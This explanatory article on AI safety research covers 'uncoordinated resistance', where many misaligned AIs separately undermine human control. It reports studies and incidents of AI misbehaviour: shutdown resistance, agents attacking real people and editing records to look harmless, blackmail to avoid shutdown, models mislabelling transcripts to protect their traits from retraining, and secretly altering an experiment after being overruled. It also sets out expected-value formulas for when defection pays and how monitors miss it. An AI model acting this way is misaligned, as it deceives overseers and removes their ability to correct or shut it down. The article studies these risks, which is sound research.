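# Uncoordinated resistance by many misaligned AIs

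## What uncoordinated resistance means

Uncoordinated resistance is a scenario in AI safety research in which many AI systems work against human control, each for its own reasons, until people can no longer recover that control. No AI in the scenario helps another or counts on another's help. Two other scenarios get more attention: a single superhuman AI that takes over the world, and a coalition of AIs that takes over together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set the three side by side in 2025, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

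Researchers group all three under "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, uses that label for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise allows for anything from a single AI to many. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that existing systems showed early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause a loss of control.

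### Basic terms

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives the example of an AI designed to make money on the stock market. If the AI loses money because it misjudged a share price, the loss is only a mistake. Misaligned behaviour is competent pursuit of the wrong aim, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

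Almost any AI will probably be misaligned to some degree, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of Carlsmith's argument, objects that mild misalignment does not support the conclusion that AIs would disempower humanity. For that, an AI would need to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or to value some other goal so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm. The objection is especially relevant to scenarios with many AIs, where it is easy to wrongly infer that most AIs would resist from the claim that most are slightly misaligned. One reply is that a mildly misaligned AI, which merely hides its mistakes or skips a tedious check, can still damage human control if enough others do the same. That may be right, but the argument then depends entirely on these small harms adding up, which needs its own defence.

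Oversight is the human ability to watch, correct, retrain or shut down an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control in nearly the same terms, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A human can be part of a process and still have very little control over it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems after as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mostly confirming one demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the person.

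Defection is any act by an AI against oversight or its instructions, from a small evasion to open escape. Carlsmith's term, power-seeking, is narrower. It means trying to gain and keep power in ways nobody intended, where power includes resources, freedom, survival and protection from modification. An AI that falsifies a test result to finish its task list has defected, but it may not be seeking power.

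Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, and it can happen without an AI ruler. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* compares the human position to that of chimpanzees today, who are powerless even though no single person or institution governs the world. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They also summarise three routes that Adam Bales set out in 2024: AIs may dominate people, leave them unable to get what they want, or become the ones who decide humanity's future. Separate AIs with clashing aims could hardly dominate people jointly, but incapacitating them, the second route, looks much more within reach.

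### Alone, together, or separately

Carlsmith first classifies AI power-seeking by how many AIs a catastrophe requires. One AI is enough in unilateral power-seeking, while in multilateral power-seeking it takes several, which may or may not coordinate.

In his example of uncoordinated resistance, the most advanced model at company A goes rogue. People ask the most advanced model at company B to help stop it, and then that model goes rogue too. Neither model helps the other or expects help. If company B's model pretended to assist people while covering for company A's model, the two would be coordinating. If company A's model could have won regardless of what company B's model did, the case would be unilateral.

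On this definition, AIs can coordinate without exchanging messages, if each correctly anticipates what the others will do and acts on it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI monitor that approves another AI's behaviour even though it recognises the behaviour as a bid for power. The approval would look the same from outside if the monitor were skimming every log to finish sooner. In that case the two AIs would have failed without coordinating, because the monitor would have approved anything and the AI under review had no reason to rely on it.

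Some safety measures target coordination between AIs. For example, developers can monitor the messages that AIs exchange, or give different AIs different incentives. Monitoring messages doesn't help against AIs that resist without ever cooperating.

Whether the AIs coordinate also changes what someone who fears them has to explain. Coalitions and uncoordinated resistance both require several misaligned AIs, whereas a scenario with a single rogue AI requires only one. Someone who fears a coalition must also explain why the AIs could strike a deal, why each would accept a smaller share of the winnings, and why they would ally with one another when some could have allied with humans. Someone who fears uncoordinated resistance instead has to explain why so many AIs turned against humans without any agreement and, where the danger depends on it, why they did so at around the same time. The two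 scenarios can be hard to tell apart, because a war or one visible AI revolt may change whether resisting is worthwhile for many AIs at once.

### What counts as one AI

Whether resistance involves many AIs depends on how AIs are counted. Carlsmith now prefers the simplest rule, which counts each copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) as a separate AI. He admits that the rule has odd results. A single conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might draw on several copies, yet it feels like dealing with one agent. And if one copy escapes, duplicates itself and the duplicates take over, he would still call that unilateral, because the loss of control began with a single AI.

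He used to count systems as one agent if they came from the same lineage and worked towards the same outcome in the world. Copies that all wanted the same future were then one agent, while copies that each wanted power for themselves were many, much as the clones of an egoist would be rivals. One could also count each model as one agent, or a developer's whole family of related models.

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs ten thousand copies of one model, each in a different office, and every copy begins to hide failed checks from its supervisor without any contact with the others. This is large-scale uncoordinated resistance if each copy counts as a separate AI, or one misaligned AI with a wide reach if the model counts as a single AI, but the harm in the offices is the same.

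Copies of one model share their weights, which explains why they would be misaligned together. It is harder to explain why they would act independently, because copies that want the same thing are natural allies. Models from different developers could more easily be expected to act separately, but it is harder to believe that all of them are misaligned. Correlated misalignment, the tendency of separate AIs to be misaligned together because they share a cause such as a training method, makes this more plausible. Carlsmith expects some of it to persist across model generations and across companies that train in similar ways. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests that a news event most copies of an AI learn about could act as a shared trigger, revealing a readiness to grab power in many of them at the same moment, with no plotting beforehand.

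The number of distinct models involved also affects the remedy. A developer that withdraws a faulty model stops every copy on its own servers at once, so ten thousand defections by one model may need only one correction, while defections by ten companies' models may need ten. Withdrawing a model this way helps the human side only while the copies remain on the developer's servers.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared exploits on a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. The case involved many AIs if each copy counts separately, or one family of AI if the copies are grouped by developer, but the agents were coordinated either way.

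### A world where AIs watch AIs

The scenario assumes a society that has handed much of its work to AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a society in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk from February 2023. In that society, AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write the large majority of code, do most trading, handle complicated litigation and would fight any war. People who work in these fields rely on AI even to understand what is going on.

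Christiano argued that when humans cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision, they tend to train AIs on results, which rewards whatever makes the results look good. He also argued that because events move too fast for people to check, other AI systems detect and correct most bad behaviour by AIs. He did not regard this reliance on AIs as bad in itself, and his optimistic futures include it too. In such a world a single misbehaving AI is usually manageable, because the others oppose it or alert a human. The arrangement fails if the AIs that run monitoring, policing and infrastructure all turn out to want humans out of the way.

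He thought in 2023 that if every deep-learning system turned on people at once, humanity would probably be fine. The monitoring he envisioned has since become ordinary practice. Anderson notes that developers usually assign a different model to watch an AI's work, though less often one from a different family.

Christiano's account of the failure is closer to a revolt than to uncoordinated resistance. His AIs hold back while they expect other AIs to crush a rebellion, and join once they expect the others to, which is coordination by anticipation in Carlsmith's sense. The uncoordinated scenario takes its setting from his account but leaves out the mutual expectation.

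### Global vulnerability

Carlsmith calls the dangerous state of such a world a global vulnerability condition. He separates motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it is able to do. In a global vulnerability condition, humanity keeps its power only through some mix of people successfully restricting the AIs' options and the AIs choosing not to seek power even though they would have a real chance of getting it. A vulnerability is global if a failure has a non-trivial chance of ending in full loss of control, and local if the worst outcome is contained. For example, an AI that could manipulate its own training to protect its values, but could not escape or take over, creates a local vulnerability.

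Such a condition does not imply that AIs will rebel. Carlsmith compares it to running an experiment beside a supervolcano, which requires that the volcano not erupt, even though it may never have been going to. Ordinary training might leave an AI uninterested in a 1% chance of ruling the world if pursuing it required lying, stealing and murder.

He thinks people may well avoid building a single AI that could overpower everyone else. That hope depends on other powerful AIs to hold the strongest one in check. If those AIs each independently stopped taking human instructions, people would lose their defence without anyone having conspired against it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a role-playing exercise in Washington that ran into the same dependence. The players shut down AI worldwide after one system went rogue, but lost anyway to a version that survived on a few computers.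 They noted afterwards that they had also unplugged the AIs that might have competed with it. The exercise is weak evidence about the world because it reflects what its players find plausible, but the dilemma is easy to recognise.

How exposed people are depends on how much of the checking needs AIs that are capable of resisting. Carlsmith lists several alternatives: AI tools that are not agents, AIs that care only about the task in front of them, conventional software whose properties humans can verify, and humans themselves. Searching code for backdoors, for example, does not seem to require long-term ambitions. Relying on these alternatives for monitoring would leave fewer AIs in a position to defect, but Carlsmith still expects the default path to lead to global vulnerability of some kind.

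### Delegation without resistance

People can also lose control when no AI opposes them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this passive loss of control. Competitive pressure and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, which then grow too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene. *The Oversight Game* (2025) attributes it to unwarranted trust and to decisions that become too complex or numerous to check. A closely related idea is gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and states slowly stop responding to human preferences.

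Uncoordinated resistance is a form of active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. If people try to take back a decision they delegated to an AI and it hides, stalls or copies itself elsewhere, it is resisting. If it hands the decision over, the problem was delegation, which people can in principle reverse, though perhaps with great difficulty or expense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concentrates on active loss of control because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable.

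In practice the two will often occur together. A supervisor who approves everything in twenty seconds has already delegated the decision, so an AI that defects under that supervisor needs little skill to get away with it.

### What has to be true

Uncoordinated resistance can threaten humanity only if enough AIs defect, their separate acts add up, and humans fail to correct them in time.

How many AIs are enough depends on how vulnerable the world already is. In the two-company example it takes two, because people had nothing else to call on. Where thousands of independent monitors could step in, it takes far more. Each defector needs the capability to undermine control, the propensity to use it and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, which are the factors the *International AI Safety Report 2026* examines. It also needs a reason to act without allies. *Could a single rogue AI destroy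 humanity* criticizes researchers for treating misbehaviour in about 1% of cases as a good result. Across a hundred thousand deployments, 1% is a thousand defections, though most could be trivial.

The lack of coordination should hurt the AIs most when their separate acts need to add up to a larger effect. Misaligned systems would compete for power with each other as well as with humans, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out, and some would get in one another's way. The definition Chin and colleagues propose is easier to meet, since the AIs' acts only need to disrupt enough of what people rely on, and no AI has to end up with the power that people lose.

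*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI's bid for power and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. The correction time, from the start of a defection until humans have found and undone it, varies enormously. A laboratory that sees its AI open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down the same day, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers may take years to remove, if anyone manages it. Carlsmith considers it far from certain that humans would lose this contest, because serious incidents provoke recalls, new laws and better safety practice. These responses take time, and people have that time only if they can deal with one serious defection before the next begins.

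## Why an AI would resist without allies

An AI that resists alone bears all of the risk. Most early writing on power-seeking used instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, to explain why an AI might take that risk. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing power.

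Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the claim that nearly every capable AI will seek money and power, because an AI may have several goals, possibly including respect for human preferences, and a step that helps with one goal may set back the others. Carlsmith makes a similar criticism of his own 2021 report, and now thinks an AI would go rogue only if its whole situation favoured doing so.

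In his account, an AI must first be able to make plans, act on them and consider rogue plans. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Finally, going rogue has to look better to the AI than its best alternative.

### One AI's choice

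Carlsmith illustrates this last condition with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to move abroad and live under a false identity. Her satisfaction is how happy she is with her present job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms, and her inhibition is how much she minds lying and stealing to get it. Her aversion to failure is how much she wants to avoid getting caught.

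Carlsmith draws the comparison as a diagram. Written as an inequality, an AI resists if

$$pA - I - (1-p)F > S$$

where *p* is the chance of success as the AI estimates it, *A* is ambition, *I* is inhibition, *F* is aversion to failure and *S* is satisfaction with not resisting. This is a simplification, since Carlsmith doesn't assume that AIs strictly maximise expected value, only that they give more weight to likelier outcomes. He also designed the framework for bids for power, but the same comparison works for smaller defections.

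Suppose an AI could either escape from its developer's servers or hide an error in a report it has just finished. The numbers below are invented, with carrying on as normal worth 10 to the AI.

| | Escape | Hiding an error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with not resisting (*S*) | 10 | 8 |
| Ambition (*A*) | 500 | 10 |
| Inhibition (*I*) | 20 | 0.5 |
| Aversion to failure (*F*) | 100 | 4 |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 5% | 95% |
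| Value of resisting | −90 | 8.8 |

Escape is a poor choice for this AI, even though success would be worth fifty times as much as normal work. Its chance of success would have to be about 22% for escape to be worth attempting. Admitting the error is worth 8, because the AI would have to redo the work. Hiding the error is slightly better, but only lets the AI carry on as if nothing had happened.

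Small defections are also easier to deter. If better checks cut the chance of hiding the error from 95% to 85%, the value of hiding it falls to 7.4 and the AI does better to admit it. Raising the AI's inhibition from 0.5 to 2 also makes admitting the error the better choice. By contrast, removing the AI's inhibitions about escape only raises the value of escaping to −70, because the poor odds and the consequences of failure are enough to deter it.

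Allies would change the calculation for escape much more than for the hidden error. If they raised the chance of escape to 40% and took half the gains, escaping would be worth 20, twice as much as staying. A lone AI has a lower chance of escape, so it will tend to prefer acts that are small, local and hard to notice. Such acts also require less of the AI, because it can hide an error without having any long-term goal.

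There are at least two exceptions. The first is an AI that expects to be deleted and so has less to lose. If it values deletion at −100, the same as a failed escape, even the 5% attempt is worth making. The second is an AI capable enough to be nearly certain of success, for which the penalty for failure hardly matters. Carlsmith extends this point to many AIs that could each go rogue easily and independently.

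### The free-rider problem of revolt

Even if misaligned AIs would all be better off without human control, that shared interest may not give each of them a further reason to resist. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why shared interests often fail to produce action. If everyone in a large group enjoys a benefit whether or not they helped produce it, each member does best to let the others do the work. Gordon Tullock applied this point to revolutions in *The Paradox of Revolution* (1971). A better government benefits people who stayed home as much as those who fought, and one more fighter hardly changes the result. Tullock concluded that whether someone joins depends almost entirely on the private rewards and dangers.

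The same reasoning applies to AIs if each one would gain from human disempowerment. Let *B* be the value of that outcome to one AI, *d* the amount by which its own participation raises the chance of the outcome, *r* its private reward and *c* its expected cost. It then takes part only if

$$dB + r > c$$

Suppose *B* is 500 and the AI is one of ten thousand, each of which raises the revolt's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Its contribution to that chance raises its expected payoff by 0.05, while a 5% risk of a punishment worth −100 lowers it by 5, a hundred times as much. Without a private reward, the AI should leave the revolt to others, and the others should reason the same way.

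An AI that hides an error gets the whole benefit itself. Private gains like this can explain why many AIs would defect separately, whereas a shared interest in ending human control cannot. Humans could then be disempowered as a side effect, even if none of the AIs wanted that. Conflicting aims among the AIs weaken the shared interest further, since an AI could be worse off under another AI than under humans.

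The argument has limits. Olson thought small groups often secure common benefits because each member's contribution makes a visible difference. In Carlsmith's two-company example, the second model's defection decides the outcome, so *d* is large. Copies of one model that all want the same future for the world also have little reason to free-ride, since a copy that gets deleted while advancing their common goal loses little by its own standards. And *d* can change, because in threshold models of revolt each participant's willingness to join depends on how many others already have.

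### Shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested whether AIs would resist shutdown without allies. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

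Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after the researchers made clear that shutdown came before its current task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a less alarming explanation, which is that the instructions were ambiguous. The company's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure. The model complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, so even trying to save its answers first counted as non-compliance. Over 1,000 runs, Gemini complied 7% of the time with the original instructions, and 84% of the time when the user had told it in advance to allow a shutdown. When the instructions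 also put shutdown ahead of the maths, it complied every time.

The team then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. This is evidence against the worry that AIs with nothing to lose would resist, at least for that model, although Gemini may not have believed the threat. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, it considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini also always complied when they were ordered to shut down after finishing the task.

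The two teams disagree less than it first appears. Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to finish the task, and they don't claim to have found a general will to survive. They report finding the resistance in roughly the second set-up they tried, so it did not take a long search for an unusual prompt. But their clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than its own.

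People still dispute whether resisting shutdown to finish a task is a harmless confusion. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it is the reasoning that theorists of instrumental convergence warned about, and that current models merely give more weight to explicit instructions. Developers cannot write an instruction against every useful but unwanted act. Another commenter replied that a model that avoids shutdown to finish one assigned task may have no general tendency to preserve itself. That seems right about what the experiment shows, but an AI doesn't need such a tendency to defect alone, because finishing the task is a private reward that it can want without allies.

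Thorstad urges caution because the test involved one task in which resisting did no significant harm, and because clearer instructions removed the behaviour. He also argues that the problem lies mostly with Grok 4. This is true of the runs in which the researchers told models to allow shutdown, but without that instruction three models resisted about nine times in ten. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which covers systems up to mid-2025, rates the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible" and finds no study whose results clearly apply to real use.

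Newer models comply with stop requests more often, though none does so every time. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and gave the tested models a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

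Most models resisted more often when they had no way to check the stop request. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's resistance rate rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Some of this may be prudence, because an outsider can easily sabotage an agent that obeys every stop message. When the researchers planted fake stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

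Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every failure. On the developers' sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses, or roughly 180 out of 21,000 responses, came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some of these look like confusion, since 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on those sessions agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, the model put its task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done. One model, Kimi K3, treated a warning about its budget as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that such stated reasons do not establish a model's real motives.

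### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents had acted outside the limits of a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models, each of which had to find a way into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

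Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only to approved organisations, took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs combined. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

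AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the rate. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

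AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task, which again looks like a private reward. At first, AISI could not tell how far the agent believed that its targets were fictional. To investigate this for the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

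The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. A model that was simply confused should have behaved better once it had the facts, so confusion is a much weaker explanation here than it was for the maths problems, where clear instructions resolved the problem. The result also complicates Carlsmith's framework, because what a model says about harm may be a poor guide to its inhibitions, and the model may not have weighed the harm at all before acting.

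According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic did its own analysis by restarting the session from one point in the record. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

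The 10 runs are not 10 independent cases of an AI acting alone. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Anthropic (2026) recounts a clearer example from outside the laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

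## How far separate AIs fail together

Separate AIs can fail together without cooperating. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other. Cooperation can make failures dependent, but so can a shared cause, as when two students in different rooms give the same wrong answer because their textbook has a misprint. Uncoordinated resistance rules out cooperation, so if the AIs tend to turn on people together, the tendency has to come from something they share.

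### Ten models

Suppose that ten models are in wide use, that each has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that a disaster needs at least six misaligned models. If the models are independent, the chance of disaster is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k}\approx 0.00015$$

or about 0.015%, roughly one in 6,800.

Suppose instead there is a 5% chance of a flaw that affects all ten models, such as a gap in a training method that every developer uses. To keep each model's overall chance of misalignment at 10%, the chance that it goes wrong independently has to fall to about 5.3%. The chance of disaster is then about 5%, which is 340 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Someone assessing the models one at a time would find the same 10% in both cases.

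These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on how likely the shared flaw is. Even if the flaw has only a 1% chance of existing, the chance of disaster is about 1%, nearly seventy times what it would be if the models failed independently. The conclusion depends far more on how many misaligned models it takes to cause a disaster.

| Misaligned models needed, out of ten | Chance if independent | Chance with a 5% shared flaw |
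|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 5.0% |

Dependence makes it more likely that many models are bad at once, and also that none are. With the shared flaw, there is a 55% chance that all ten models are sound, compared with 35% if they are independent. Dependence therefore improves safety when one or two bad models out of ten can do the damage, but it is a serious problem when it takes four or more. In Carlsmith's two-company example, where there are only two models and both have to go rogue, the shared flaw raises the chance of that from 1% to about 5.3%.

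The example assumes that either every model has the shared flaw or none does, but a real flaw might affect only four models out of ten. It also counts only how many models are misaligned, and a misaligned model may never get a good opportunity to defect.

### Shared causes

Separate AIs may share their weights, their training methods and data, text that other models wrote, or the outside firms that test them.

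Shared weights create the strongest dependence, but copies of a model don't always act alike. In AISI's cyber exercise, most of the Mythos 5 agents stayed within the limits. Copies share a propensity, but whether a given copy acts on it depends on its task, its surroundings and the randomness in how it generates text.

Models from different companies can misbehave in similar ways too. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from several developers into fictional workplace dilemmas. Models from different developers sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The models ran separately, so they could not have coordinated, but they all faced scenarios designed to tempt them, which was a shared cause of their misbehavior.

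Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later investigated the cause in the company's own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they attribute it mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples Anthropic used for the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think a model in an unfamiliar role falls back on what it absorbed from its initial training text, probably including science fiction about hostile AIs.

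Two of their results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. A larger set of these stories, combined with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

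Other developers also begin by training their models on huge collections of public text, so the same fallback may explain why those models resorted to blackmail. This is a conjecture because Kutasov and colleagues experimented only on Claude.

Within one company, a shared cause can also make a problem easier to fix. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The later models' scores are better evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas but did not train the later models on them. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

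Claude produced much of the material for this repair. In one dataset, it wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, then revised the answers to fit Anthropic's stated values. Leaving out that revision raised the rate of misbehaviour nineteenfold. Training on a model's output spread good behaviour here, but it could spread a flaw in the same way.

There is some evidence that a model might protect its own traits when it helps to train others. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label each one as compliant or non-compliant. The prompt warned that developers would use the non-compliant transcripts to train away such refusals. Five Claude models wrongly labelled the refusals as compliant in 62% to 86%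 of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers.

When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the false label would count against the refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. This suggests the model chose labels for their effect on training. A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%. The comparison between developers is less reliable, because the researchers picked refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

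It is debatable whether a judge like this is acting alone. If it mislabels a transcript to preserve a trait in later models, it is helping those models, even though they may not exist yet and cannot rely on its help.

### What newer models have in common

Lynch and colleagues also looked for misbehaviour that recurs across developers. In one simulation, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment on another model, and its managers had overruled it. Twelve models each ran the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

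But all twelve models sometimes went against the managers' decision openly, each blocking or changing the experiment without permission and telling the team in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. Almost all the cases where a model hid its defiance came from one model. The shared failure was less dangerous because people can correct an open act much more easily.

In a second simulation, a company founder wanted help concealing a suspicious payment to himself. Eleven of thirteen models tampered with the company's records at least once, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs. This was a shared failure but not defection, because the models did what their user asked. Tampering rates did not depend very closely on which developer made the model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the records in 13 runs and its Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

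We can't infer from these rates how strongly misalignment is correlated across models, because the researchers adjusted each scenario to elicit failures from a few of them. The models that behaved well might have failed in a different version.

### Shared mistakes

Researchers have far more data on ordinary mistakes than on misalignment. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the group of 349, compared with 13% for random guessing, and 60% of the time in the group of 71, compared with 33%.

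Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, and so did more accurate models. Among the 71 models, a one standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer over 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

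Both older and newer tests found different models making the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Part of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues concede that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may settle on those. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models could agree because they are right. That would help explain why accurate models agree more, though it seems unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between 33% and 60%.

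If two models make the same mistake about Colombian law, that is relevant to whether one can monitor the other, but it is not evidence about whether both would resist shutdown. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A monitor could miss another AI's defection in the same way, even if it had no wish to help.

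Adding more checkers may not help much either. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviews a quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, so the difference may not all be error.

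### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Developers who accept that no safety technique is perfect often rely on several at once. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine when this works. They imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

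Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The conditions include an AI that learns early to fake good behaviour, a sudden jump in capability, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, is vulnerable to five of the seven. Using AI raters instead is vulnerable to those five and to collusion between AIs. Weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, is vulnerable to the same six.

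These three techniques also have a low safety tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Techniques that would fail under different conditions tend to have a higher one. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world but does not act in it, avoids most of the shared weaknesses. However, it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that fears falling behind has little reason to choose it.

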